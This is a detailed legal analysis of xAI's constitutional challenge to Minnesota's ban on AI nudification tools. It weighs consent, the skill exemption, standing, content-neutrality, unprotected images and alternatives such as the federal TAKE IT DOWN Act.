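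xAI wants an express exception for parody that would cover realistic images too, according to FOX 9. That would settle the Reflecting Pool case, but at a cost. Someone who posts a convincing nude of a female politician can call it satire, and a broad exception would give him a defence. Most of the political examples xAI has publicised involve men with bare chests, who are the easiest subjects for its argument.

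### When the subject agrees

The statute applies even when the person depicted consents, and neither side disputes this. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," the company's lawyer, Robert Dunn, told Frank at the August hearing, The Next Web reported. Read literally, the law would also let that user sue xAI over the image she requested, though she would struggle to prove damages.

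The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies that she can pose for a real nude instead. If so, the law limits only how she can make such an image. The office compares her to a teacher in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), a challenge to the federal ban on breaking the digital locks on films. The challengers said the ban would stop a fifth-grade teacher from extracting a DVD clip for her class. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., answered that she could show the same scene by fast-forwarding to it on a DVD player.

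The comparison works for an ordinary nude photograph, but not for an edit meant to show something a camera cannot. The shopper would have to buy the shorts before she could photograph herself in them. A woman deciding on breast reconstruction after cancer may want to see how she would look after the operation, which a mirror can't show her. The pupils in *Green* saw the same film either way, but these women would not get the picture they wanted.

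A better reason for leaving consent out is that software cannot easily check it. A man who uploads his neighbour's photograph can tick a box saying he has her permission, or claim to be her. An exception that accepted his word would be nearly useless, and one that demanded proof of identity would require people to give their personal details to companies that make nude images. Even so, these problems do not explain why a company should face a penalty when it has checked properly and the subject agreed.

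Legislators evidently knew how to make a law depend on consent. The criminal bill that the House received in May did, as did the Senate's version, according to track.mn. A judge who read consent into the nudification law would be adding a rule that the legislature left out of that law but included in another bill the same spring.

### Pictures made from a name

An image generator may need only a famous person's name, not an uploaded photograph, because it has learned what the person looks like from pictures in its training data. The statute covers an image that software has "altered or generated", and "generated" seems to include pictures made from text alone.

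The rest of the definition makes it doubtful that the law covers images generated from a name alone. The intimate part must be one "not depicted in an original unaltered image or video", which requires comparing two pictures. The law prohibits letting a user "nudify an image or video", and someone who types only a name has no image to nudify. Requiring an original would not make the word "generated" redundant, because many programs produce a wholly new picture from an uploaded one. A victim's lawyer could argue that the photographs in the training data are the originals, but it would be hard to say which of several thousand a judge should use.

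The state also seems to read the ban as applying only to existing photographs. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office writes that the ban takes effect "only when a photograph of someone who chose to cover their breasts" goes through the software. The office was addressing a different point, about people who go topless, so this may not be its considered position on text prompts. If the office stands by this wording, a realistic nude of a film star made from her name alone would be lawful under this statute.

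This reading would still protect private people fairly well, since a general model can seldom reproduce their faces unless the user supplies a picture. It would also exclude some of xAI's political examples from the law. If the Reflecting Pool image came from a written description of well-known men, the law may not cover it, regardless of what a court decides about chests and parody.

### Detailed prompts and the technical-skill exemption

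An artist might write a long description of a pose, the lighting and the composition, study the result, and revise her instructions thirty times. She would surely be using artistic judgment in "directing, shaping, or controlling the output", which is how the statute describes technical skill. xAI could argue that her picture deserves the same treatment as one made in Photoshop.

The exemption depends on how much skill the tool requires, not how much the artist has. If a teenager can get a nude from Grok Imagine with one short sentence, the artist's thirty revisions do not make the exemption apply. Some tools require very little skill. In April, FOX 9 reporters gave a free app simple instructions and had a convincing fake photograph and video in less than a minute.

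The exemption therefore protects a kind of software, and artists only indirectly. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says the law preserves the ability of a "human creator" to make expressive images, but a satirist who cannot retouch photographs must learn or hire someone who can. The US Copyright Office did conclude in January 2025 that prompts alone generally give users too little control over the result to make them its authors. But that conclusion concerns who owns a picture, and the First Amendment also protects people who express themselves with very little effort.

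By August, Grok refused to nudify the photograph that FOX 9 had used in April, though other sites still complied. If a company's filters became so good that only a technically gifted user could get round them, the company could argue that its service requires substantial skill "to nudify an image". That reading would turn the exemption into something close to a safe harbor for tools with strong filters.

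The argument is clever but probably too favorable to the company. Skill at defeating a filter is different from the creative control that the definition describes, and once one user shares a successful request, others can copy it without any skill. If even one plain request worked, that would also show that the service did not require skill. But the text does not rule the argument out, and accepting it would make the strict liability that xAI complains about less strict. The office's main brief does not discuss the argument.

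### How a state court could narrow the wording

Federal judges can decide whether a Minnesota law violates the US Constitution, but the Minnesota Supreme Court has final authority over what the law means. If that court interprets a law narrowly, federal courts must accept that interpretation when they decide whether the law is constitutional.

An interpretation still has to fit the law's words. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), the US Supreme Court said that a law must be "readily susceptible" to a narrower reading and that federal courts would not rewrite state laws. The Minnesota Supreme Court applied a similar limit in *State v. Hensel* (2017), when it struck down a law against disturbing public meetings because it found no reasonable way to narrow it.

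Under this standard, a court could probably fix some of the nudification law's problems. It could hold that "breast" means a woman's breast, despite the words that follow it, or that the absurdity of a scene can be considered when deciding whether an image is realistic. It could fairly easily require an original photograph. It could not easily remove the inner thigh, because the list names it and legislators chose this list to replace the narrower one. Nor could it easily read consent into the law. A court might limit the law to pictures that show a body part in a sexual way, reasoning that the list came from a sexual assault statute. That would exclude both the Reflecting Pool and the running shorts examples, but the legislature borrowed only the list, and this reading would restore part of the intent requirement it left out.

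In a footnote, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office says that Frank should ask the Minnesota Supreme Court what "intimate part" means if existing state law does not settle it. This procedure, called certification, lets a federal court get an answer about state law from the state's highest court before deciding the federal issue. The office relies on *Mckesson v. Doe* (2020), in which a police officer sued the organiser of a protest where someone else had injured him. The US Supreme Court told the lower court to ask Louisiana's highest court whether state law allowed such a suit before deciding whether the First Amendment forbade it.

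Certification would help Minnesota only if the Minnesota Supreme Court read the law narrowly. In *Mckesson*, the Louisiana Supreme Court replied that state law allowed the suit, so the constitutional question remained. Even a narrow reading may not be enough. The Minnesota Supreme Court once limited a St. Paul ordinance on hateful symbols to "fighting words", a category of speech that the government may usually punish. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the US Supreme Court accepted that reading but still struck down the ordinance because it covered only fighting words on particular subjects.

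The proposal also covers only the definition. The office does not ask the state court to decide what it means to "allow" nudification or how much skill is "substantial", although those answers would matter at least as much to xAI. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the rest of the brief, in which the office defends the speedo example as a proper use of the law. If the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that defence, it would have no reason to narrow the definition in the way most likely to help it survive xAI's challenge.

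## Whether the law regulates speech or a tool

A court also has to decide whether the law regulates speech or a tool, however it reads the definition. xAI calls the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech", Bot Mutiny reported. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says the law bans a product feature, and that the suit should fail before a judge has to choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny. No judge has ruled on these arguments in this case, so the best guide is how courts have treated cameras, DVD software and chatbots.

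### Who speaks when Grok Imagine makes a picture

If a user asks Grok Imagine for a picture of a shirtless governor riding a bear, the user has thought up the joke and the software draws it. In its July brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office wrote of xAI that "the only First Amendment interests arguably at stake are of its users". The office later pointed out that xAI's own complaint describes Grok Imagine's output as "images and videos that users create".

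xAI could try to claim the picture as its own expression. The Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that video games are speech, even though the player's choices affect what appears on the screen. xAI likewise chose how to train its model and decided to offer a "Spicy" mode. But a game's designers draw the characters and scenes in advance, while nobody at xAI had a governor on a bear in mind.

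The same difficulty arises under *Moody v. NetChoice*, where the Supreme Court said that a social network expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to display. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether that would still be true if the company left the decision to an AI system, because then perhaps no person would have made an expressive choice. A company is even further from making such a choice when its image generator answers one user's request in seconds.

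xAI also has reasons not to press the claim. If Grok's pictures are the company's own speech, it becomes harder to blame users for them in the lawsuits that victims have brought. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, xAI instead argues that a company attacking a law as overbroad need not show that it speaks at all.

Both sides can cite the best-known ruling on AI output, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue and said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had not explained to her satisfaction why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

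Minnesota cites *Garcia* because Conway treated the app as a product. But she limited that holding to defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, which is close to what Minnesota says xAI cannot do. The free-speech group FIRE, which wants courts to protect speech "regardless of the means used for expression", supported an appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. It is an early decision by one trial judge in Florida, so it has little weight in Minnesota.

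xAI has an older precedent from Minnesota itself. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special state tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. The case shows that a state can burden speech by burdening the materials people make it with. The office answers that the newspaper was itself a speaker, while xAI only supplies others. That is a fair distinction, because xAI is more like the company that sold the ink. But the ink seller's customers still have rights, and a ban on ink for certain kinds of pictures would restrict them.

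The state therefore has the better argument about xAI's own speech, at least as xAI has presented its case, but the state's argument that nobody's speech is involved is much weaker.

### Whether xAI can assert its users' rights

People can normally assert only their own rights in court. The exception, called third-party standing, usually requires that someone has suffered an injury, has a close relationship with the people whose rights are at stake, and can show that something hinders those people from suing for themselves. In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), the Supreme Court let a white defendant object that prosecutors had removed Black jurors because of their race. He had his own interest in a fair trial, and the jurors had little reason to sue over their removal.

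xAI faces penalties of up to $500,000 an image, which should be injury enough. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says there is no sign that users cannot sue for themselves. *Powers* suggests otherwise, because the Court counted the jurors' small financial stake as an obstacle. A user whose joke Grok has refused to draw has even less money at stake. The Minnesota law does not penalise users either, so that user would have to persuade a judge that the state was to blame for the company's filter.

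Courts are more willing to let a party assert other people's rights when it claims that a law is overbroad. In *Secretary of State of Maryland v. Joseph H. Munson Co.* (1984), a professional fundraiser challenged a state limit on how much charities could spend on raising money. The Supreme Court let the company rely on the charities' free-speech rights because the limit hurt its business and it could be expected to argue the case properly. Four years later, in *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association*, the Court let booksellers assert their customers' rights against a law on displaying sexual material where children could see it. Like the booksellers, xAI would have to pay the penalty under a law that also restricts its customers' access to the material.

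The office answers that a bookseller wants to sell the books. xAI, by contrast, forbids what the office calls "the very conduct that the Nudification Ban proscribes" and punishes users who try it. The office relies on *Advantage Media v. City of Eden Prairie* (2005), a billboard case from the federal trial court in Minnesota, for the rule that a challenger's interests must be consistent with those of the people it wants to represent.

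That answer is weak because the statute covers more images than xAI's policy does. xAI prohibits "nudifying real persons", while the statute also covers a clothed man edited into a speedo and perhaps a shirtless politician. xAI can prohibit nudification and still object to a law that bans more than that. The office weakens its argument by defending the speedo example, because it accepts that the law goes further than a ban on nudity.

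The state's argument is stronger for a woman who wants a nude edit of her own photograph. The part of xAI's policy that the office quotes makes no exception for people who consent. If xAI would refuse her request, its interests conflict with hers, even though its lawyer used a user who nudifies herself as an example in August. xAI's claim to represent its users may therefore be weakest on consent, which Kosseff thought was probably the law's most important problem. The swimwear examples also depend on what Grok allows, since X announced in January that nobody could use Grok's account to put real people in bikinis.

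Ellison's motion to dismiss, filed on August 19, makes the same argument against xAI's standing, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026). If that argument succeeded, the suit would end without a ruling on whether the ban is constitutional. xAI would probably raise the First Amendment again as a defence if Minnesota tried to fine it.

### What a picture shows and what software does

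The leading case on content-based laws is *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Clyde Reed's church in Arizona met in different places and put up signs directing people to its services. The town set a lower size limit for these signs than for political ones and required the church to remove them soon after each service. The town was not hostile to churches, but the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny because the rules for a sign depended on its message.

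*Reed* undermines one of the state's arguments. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes *Ward v. Rock Against Racism*, in which the Court called the government's purpose "the controlling consideration" in deciding whether a law is neutral. The Court explained in *Reed* that purpose is controlling only if the law's text is already neutral. Protecting people's dignity is a strong reason for Minnesota's law, but that purpose can't by itself make the law content-neutral.

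The office therefore needs the law's text to be content-neutral, and it relies on *City of Austin*, the billboard case. But the rule in that case depended on where a sign stood in relation to what it advertised, while applying the Minnesota law requires checking the picture's content for a breast or an inner thigh.

The office replies that nudity is not a message. It cites *City of Erie v. Pap's A.M.* (2000), in which the Supreme Court upheld a public nudity ban that applied to nude dancers, and notes that the Minnesota law treats politicians and pop stars alike. But a ban on public nudity differs from a ban on pictures of naked people. Treating politicians and pop stars alike shows that Minnesota is not favoring a viewpoint, but under *Reed* a restriction on a whole subject is also content-based. In the *Playboy* case, which the office cites, the Court held that a rule for sexual television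 channels was content-based because the speech it restricted was "defined by its content".

*Ness v. City of Bloomington* (2021) may be the most troublesome precedent for the state, and the state's August brief does not discuss it. Sally Ness filmed a mosque and its school in a Minnesota suburb because she believed they were violating their permit. The city had banned photographing children in its parks without a parent's consent. The Eighth Circuit held that taking pictures is protected because it is a step in producing speech. It also held that the ban was content-based, since an official would have to check whether a picture showed a child, and that the city could not apply it to her filming.

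Like Minnesota, the city wanted to protect people from unwanted images, and its rule also applied before anyone shared them. The Supreme Court decided *City of Austin* the following year, so a rule is no longer content-based merely because someone has to look at a picture to apply it. But a rule about pictures of children still depends on what the pictures show, and Judge Frank has to follow *Ness* unless the Eighth Circuit or the Supreme Court overrules it.

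#### The software cases

Minnesota's better precedents are cases about code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, a magazine publisher who had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. A federal appeals court in New York agreed with Corley that computer code can be speech, but it upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted what the code made a computer do. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, so Minnesota's law would still have to pass a First Amendment test even if a court fully accepted the state's argument based on *Corley*.

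In *Green v. Department of Justice*, the source of the lock-pick comparison, computer security researcher Matthew Green and others challenged the same copyright statute. The court in Washington, D.C., held that the statute regulates breaking digital locks and selling the means to break them, whatever someone later does with the film. In both cases, the rule was the same for a cartoon and a war documentary. Minnesota's rule depends on what the picture shows, so a closer comparison would be a law that banned lock picks only if they opened the bookstore's erotica section.

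The office also cites *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), about computer files for 3D-printing guns. Its two briefs describe the decision differently. In July the office said that the company "did not allege" that the code was expressive enough to trigger the First Amendment, but in August it wrote that the code was "not expressive". If the July description is right, the company lost because its complaint left out that allegation, and the case offers much less support for a general rule about software.

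A fourth case the office quotes, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), fits the argument even less well. In it, a federal appeals court said that tools for communicating "are not content in and of themselves". The court was explaining why a website deserved immunity under Section 230 for features that helped users find one another's posts, so a judge who applied the sentence to Grok Imagine could end up shielding xAI.

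#### Better arguments for neutrality

Two cases that Minnesota's August brief does not use could help the state more. In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images without consent, and applied only intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that the same picture could be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the person in it had agreed to its being shared, so the law was about privacy, not content. Minnesota's nudification law applies regardless of consent, which spares the state from having to prove that consent was absent but makes the *Austin* argument much harder to use.

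*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) is newer and more promising for Minnesota. Texas requires pornographic websites to check that visitors are adults, a rule that depends on what the sites show. The Supreme Court still applied intermediate scrutiny, because Texas may keep such material from children and the burden on adults was incidental to doing so. Minnesota could argue that it is stopping images nobody has a right to make, and that any burden on lawful edits is also incidental. But an adult in Texas can see the material after showing identification, while a Minnesotan who wants a lawful edit has no way to qualify for it.

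On balance, xAI has the better argument that the law is content-based. The software cases show that a state can regulate what a program does, but the function Minnesota has banned is making a particular kind of picture.

### Images that the First Amendment does not protect

A state may ban some images because of their content, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office says that many nudified images can be banned on this basis. Citing *New York v. Ferber*, it argues that AI-generated pornographic images of children have no First Amendment protection. That claim is too broad, because *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* protects images of fictional children unless they are obscene. However, the Minnesota law covers only images of identifiable people.

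The harder case is an innocent photograph of a real child that software has made sexual. The challengers in *Ashcroft* had not contested the federal law's provision on altered photographs, so the Court did not rule on it. The Court did remark that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to the films in *Ferber*.

The Eighth Circuit has since considered two such pictures. In *United States v. Bach* (2005), someone had put a known boy's face on a photograph of another boy, who was naked and in a sexual pose. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the picture, because a real child had posed and the boy whose face was added would be a victim every time anyone displayed it. In *United States v. Anderson*, the bodies belonged to adults, so the court applied strict scrutiny, which it found the government had satisfied.

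An AI fake is closer to the images in *Anderson* than to those in *Bach*, because the fake body is not a real child's. Appeals courts elsewhere are less demanding. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), for example, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that sexual images made from real children's photographs are unprotected. Minnesota, however, may have to justify even this part of its ban under the most demanding constitutional test. *Anderson* suggests that the state would win, but the federal law in that case punished people who acted knowingly, and section 325E.91 does not require knowledge.

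These decisions also concern only sexual pictures, while the Minnesota law covers other pictures too. An edit that puts a girl in a bikini would often fall outside the legal definition of child pornography.

For images of adults, the main category of unprotected speech is obscenity. A fake video of a woman having sex will often meet the *Miller* test, and the women who testified for the bill described fakes that were pornographic. A realistic fake picture of the same woman bare-breasted probably would not. She might find that picture just as humiliating, but the test concerns the material's sexual character and value rather than its effect on her.

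#### What *Casillas* decided

The office cites *State v. Casillas* to extend its argument to the remaining adult images, claiming that non-consensual sexual images are "constitutionally unprotected too". Michael Casillas used a former girlfriend's passwords to get a sexual video of her, threatened to release it, and then sent it to other people. The Minnesota Supreme Court concluded that the state's law against sharing such images was not limited to unprotected categories of speech, such as obscenity, and also covered protected speech. It upheld the law because it passed strict scrutiny.

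In upholding the earlier statute in *Casillas*, the court emphasised that it punished only people who intentionally shared an image and knew or had reason to know that the person shown had not consented, and that it had exceptions for uses such as reporting crimes. The nudification law has none of these limits. *Casillas* helps Minnesota prove that protecting people from sexual images is a compelling interest, but xAI can use the opinion to show what a narrower law looks like.

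Ellison's motion to dismiss defends the law's focus on "child and revenge pornography", according to *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026), in the legal newsletter Mealey's. The label is awkward because the law does not cover revenge porn in its usual sense.

Even if an image has no First Amendment protection, xAI can object to strict liability. The bookseller in *Smith v. California* defeated a strict liability law even though a state may ban obscene books. That reasoning applies only if the law restricts speech, so whether Minnesota's law regulates speech or a tool also affects how much care a company must take to avoid liability. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, suggests that the Eighth Circuit may settle what state of mind is required to hold AI companies liable.

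### The count that *Moody* requires

*Moody* came from challenges to Texas and Florida laws that limited how social networks moderate posts. The parties had argued mostly about Facebook's news feed and YouTube's home page, although the laws might also have covered direct messages or online marketplaces. The Supreme Court sent both cases back and told the lower courts to work out everything each law covered, decide which applications of the law were unconstitutional, and compare those with the rest.

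In xAI's case, the comparison should include fake nudes from every service Minnesota can regulate, not only from Grok Imagine. An image protected by the First Amendment can still count in the state's favour if Minnesota has a good enough reason to ban it.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the comparison works. The assumptions are that one general image generator makes 10,000 images covered by the law, and that the state may ban nude fakes made without consent but may not ban satire or edits the subject wanted.

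| Kind of image | Number | If the state may ban unwanted bikini edits | If it may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude fakes made without consent | 3,000 | Valid | Valid |
| Bikini edits made without consent | 6,000 | Valid | Invalid |
| Satire and edits the subject wanted | 1,000 | Invalid | Invalid |
| Valid applications compared with invalid | | 9,000 to 1,000 | 3,000 to 7,000 |

Based on the same 10,000 images, a court would probably uphold the law under one column and strike it down under the other. A judge would therefore have to decide what the Constitution allows for bikini edits before the numbers could be of much use. The result also depends on which services are counted. If dedicated nudify sites made another 50,000 nude fakes without consent, the valid applications would outnumber the invalid ones by more than seven to one even in the last column.

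Neither side has produced real numbers, which hurts xAI more because the challenger has the burden of proof. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes *Green* to argue that a few unusual examples do not establish the "lopsided ratio" a challenger needs. It also cites two 2026 Eighth Circuit decisions, *Iowa Safe Schools v. Reynolds* and *Shamrock Hills v. Iowa*, in which challengers failed to meet that burden.

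xAI could do a good deal to fill the gap. It could take a random sample of the edits Grok Imagine makes, have people sort them under the statute's definition, and report how many covered images were satire, swimwear or unwanted nudes. The results might embarrass the company, and they still would not describe other services. But xAI is the only party with ready access to its own product's output.

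The company might also argue that it does not need to count the law's valid and invalid applications. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California accepted a facial challenge to a rule that made online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children, because the rule raised the same First Amendment problem for every business it covered. xAI could say that liability without fault is likewise a defect in every application of Minnesota's law. This is probably its best answer to *Moody*, but it works poorly for a site whose owner sells fake nudes on purpose. That owner knows what the software does, so requiring proof of knowledge would not protect him.

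xAI could avoid most of this work by asking for protection only for particular images, such as the shirtless politicians. A company can sometimes bring this kind of as-applied claim before a state enforces the law against it, although the office says xAI's would fail because Minnesota has not yet applied the law to the company. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), a web designer won a ruling that Colorado could not make her create wedding websites for same-sex couples, although she had not yet made any wedding sites and the state had not acted against her. But she and the state had agreed on many of the facts, including what her websites would say. xAI would need to describe its images with similar precision, and winning would leave the ban on fake nudes in place.

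### The test that follows from each answer

The answers lead to different tests, some of which Minnesota would pass easily.

| If a court decides that | The law faces |
|---|---|
| The law restricts nobody's speech | Rational-basis review, which requires only a reasonable justification |
| Users speak, but xAI cannot assert their rights | No test in this lawsuit, because xAI loses |
| xAI can sue, and the law is aimed at what the software does | Intermediate scrutiny |
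| xAI can sue, and the law is aimed at what the picture shows | Strict scrutiny |
| A particular image is obscene or is unprotected child pornography | Neither kind of scrutiny for banning that image, though the state may still have to prove fault |

The fourth row is the most likely result for images of adults. Users are speaking when they ask for a satirical picture, xAI has enough in common with at least some of them to assert their rights, and whether the ban applies depends on what the picture shows. Strict scrutiny would then require Minnesota to prove that no less restrictive law would work as well. If Minnesota failed, xAI would still have to overcome *Moody* before a court could strike down the whole law, and it probably could not do so on the evidence it had filed by August.

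## Whether a narrower law would protect people as well

If strict scrutiny applies, Minnesota must show that no law restricting less speech would be "at least as effective" as its ban, a phrase the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes from the *Playboy* case. In that case, fewer than one cable subscriber in 200 had asked for a channel to be blocked, and the government argued that this showed the request system had failed. The Supreme Court answered that perhaps few parents knew about the system, or few had a problem to solve. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Court kept on hold a law against showing minors sexual material online because the government had not proved that filters on home computers would work less well. Filters could also block foreign websites that the law could not reach.

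Minnesota's main reply to xAI falls short of this standard. The office writes that the older laws "have not staunched the tide" of images, and cites the 70,000 reports that xAI made in 2026. No law, including a ban on tools, stops every image, so a judge needs a rough idea of how many each law would prevent. The reports are also a poor test of the federal removal rule, which had applied for only ten weeks when xAI sued.

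The existing laws matter under intermediate scrutiny too. The office cites *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) to argue that its law is content-neutral. The Supreme Court found the Massachusetts law in that case, which kept people 35 feet from abortion clinics, to be content-neutral, but struck it down because the state had not seriously tried less intrusive measures. Massachusetts could not name one prosecution in at least 17 years under its existing laws against obstructing clinics, and it had not considered methods that worked elsewhere.

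### Minnesota's deepfake statutes

In 2023, Minnesota passed two laws against sharing sexual deepfakes. The civil one, *Cause of Action for Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025), lets people sue anyone who shared a deepfake of them knowing they had not agreed to its public release. They can recover their losses, any profit the sharer made, and a penalty of up to $100,000. A judge can also order the sharer to stop and impose a fine of up to $1,000 a day for disobeying.

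This statute includes two protections that the nudification law lacks. Courts must allow confidential filings, so a victim can sue without drawing attention to the pictures. The time limit for suing starts only when she discovers that someone has shared the fake.

The criminal statute, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake Depicting Intimate Parts or Sexual Acts*, applies to anyone who intentionally shares a fake, even with one friend, and knows, or reasonably should know, that the person depicted did not consent. The basic offence is a gross misdemeanor, but posting the fake on a website, or sharing it to harass or make money, can bring up to three years in prison. Online services are not liable solely because of material that someone else provided. Neither statute sets a deadline for platforms to remove pictures.

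The two laws are credible alternatives because they would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. Minnesota House staff noted that they closely resemble the state's laws on genuine private images, and *Casillas* upheld the criminal law on those images. How well the two laws work in practice is harder to judge. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites no prosecution or lawsuit under either deepfake statute in its August brief. After *McCullen*, that omission weakens its argument that the statutes do not work.

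### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has a removal rule and also makes it a crime to knowingly publish online a fake intimate image that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must also show that she did not consent, that she had not exposed the same thing in public or commercially, that the picture is not a matter of public concern, and that publication harmed her or was meant to. If the person is a child, they must show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence is two years for a fake of an adult and three for a fake of a child. Threatening to publish a fake is also a crime.

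James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, received a 15-year sentence in September, according to *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). He had made more than 700 images of real victims and animated figures and posted them to a site devoted to child sexual abuse. The sentence is weak evidence of what the Act can do by itself, because he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse.

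Strahler's case supports both sides. xAI can point to his long sentence for using AI to make fakes of people he knew. Minnesota can respond that after police charged him with misdemeanors in January and released him, he kept harassing women until the FBI took over in June, after more of them had come forward. Investigators also found 2,400 other images and videos on his phone, and the Act does not punish making or keeping a fake without publishing it.

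The removal rule applies to platforms that mainly host users' content, and to any service that regularly publishes or makes available non-consensual intimate images. They had until May 19, 2026 to let people request removal. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to take the image down, and it must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The victim must sign the request, identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, state a good-faith belief that it is non-consensual, and give contact details.

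The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this rule. Its chairman wrote to X and other large platforms before the deadline, according to Fox LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026). The FTC (2026) also published guidance for businesses and victims, and said it then sent warning letters to twelve companies that offer nudify tools. In late September, it was still inviting complaints about platforms that ignored removal requests, on its page *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

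The warning letters are the closest the federal government has come to using this law against nudify tools. The FTC's (2026) template, dated May 20, said that staff had reason to believe the recipient was a covered platform without a removal process, and that penalties could reach $53,088 per violation. The letter was not a formal finding. Even full compliance would change little, because a nudify site could add a removal form and keep making fake nude images of people. A woman whose altered picture went straight to one customer would have no reason to use the form.

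### What laws against sharing miss

None of these laws applies to the man in Duluth while the fake nude stays on his phone. If he sends it to a friend, he breaks Minnesota's criminal statute. If he posts it, he probably breaks the federal one too, and the woman can have it removed if she finds it. Fakes of Mallory Jones were online for more than seven months before she knew, so the 48-hour removal deadline would have started after hundreds of thousands of views.

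The state is right about this gap, but it overstates the problem of unidentified offenders. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office stresses that more than half of victims do not know who the offender is. That seriously hinders a prosecution or a lawsuit, but a removal request requires only the picture's location. Finding every copy to remove is harder, since a cropped version may not be "identical".

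Like the deepfake statutes, the federal law doesn't cover edits that put someone in swimwear. Its borrowed definition is limited to sexual acts and uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus and female nipples. A fake picture of a woman in a small bikini therefore violates none of these laws, even if someone posts it under her name to millions of people. This gap counts against the alternatives only if the First Amendment lets Minnesota ban such pictures.

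The comparison also depends on how a court defines the state's goal. If the goal is to stop anyone from making the picture, laws against sharing it don't achieve that. The office relies on this when it says that the ban is "tightly coextensive with its aim". But any law looks like the least restrictive option if its goal is defined as exactly what it does. If Minnesota's goal is to protect people from humiliation and blackmail, a judge can ask how much of that harm the older laws would prevent. The state therefore needs the court to accept that making an image is an injury in itself.

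One of the office's arguments for that position may weaken it, by implying that the state's existing laws cover more of the problem than its brief suggests. The office says that a tool has already disseminated a fake when it delivers the picture to the user who asked for it. If so, a nudify site that knows its customers lack permission may already be violating the 2023 criminal statute, which covers distribution to even one person. The immunity for other people's content might not protect the site, because its own software made the false body. But a court might reject this reading of the statute, since legislators probably wrote it with human sharers in mind.

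The laws xAI calls sufficient are probably less effective than a ban on tools would be. They do nothing about pictures that victims never find, and little about the service that made them. To survive strict scrutiny, though, Minnesota must also explain why it needed this particular ban. According to the office, xAI's brief presented only existing laws as alternatives. xAI's lawyer suggested a rewritten statute five days later, at the August hearing. The state's written answer therefore addresses the argument about existing laws, which is easier to answer, and barely addresses the possibility of a narrower statute.

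### Punishing the person who makes the picture

A state could make it a crime to create a fake nude without consent, as the bill that reached the Minnesota House in May would have done. The United Kingdom did this in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which also covers asking someone else to make one. Such a law applies when the image is created, which is when the state wants to intervene, and a carefully written one would not restrict satirists or consenting adults.

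A ban on making fakes of real people would also be easier to defend under the Constitution than a ban on possessing images of invented people. In August, an appeals court protected private possession of AI-made child abuse images but limited its ruling to images that depict no real child, Cole reported.

Under a law against users, police would still have to find the offenders, and many would be schoolchildren. A legislature could make offenders easier to find by requiring companies to report users who try to nudify adults, as they already must report apparent child abuse material. A company that runs a general image generator often knows which account made a request. A reporting requirement would not help with software that people run on their own computers, and anonymous nudify sites would be unlikely to report their customers. A law against users would therefore work best alongside a law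 against at least some tools.

### Other laws aimed at tools

By June 2026, 48 states had laws on non-consensual deepfakes, AI-generated child abuse material or both, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. Most of the approaches it describes do not regulate the tools themselves. Florida and Utah, for example, require platforms to remove intimate images on request. Texas and California go further and target the operators of nudification services. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office does not discuss either state's approach in its August brief, although *McCullen* suggests that a court will want to know why another state's method would not be enough. Outside the United States, the Amsterdam court's order against Grok banned one company's conduct after a judge had examined that company's product.

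Older American laws against tools usually include a limit that Minnesota's lacks. The copyright statute in *Corley* and *Green* bans selling a tool for breaking digital locks if it is primarily designed for that, has only limited commercial significance otherwise, or is marketed for that use. Federal wiretap law bans selling a device if the seller has reason to know that its design makes it primarily useful for secret eavesdropping. The office also cites *Weiler v. Carpenter* (1982), about advertising objects "designed or intended for use as drug paraphernalia". A general-purpose product is usually legal under such rules, even if some buyers misuse it, so the precedents Minnesota relies on concern narrower laws than its own.

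The table compares the ban, as enacted in the Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology*, with the laws xAI prefers.

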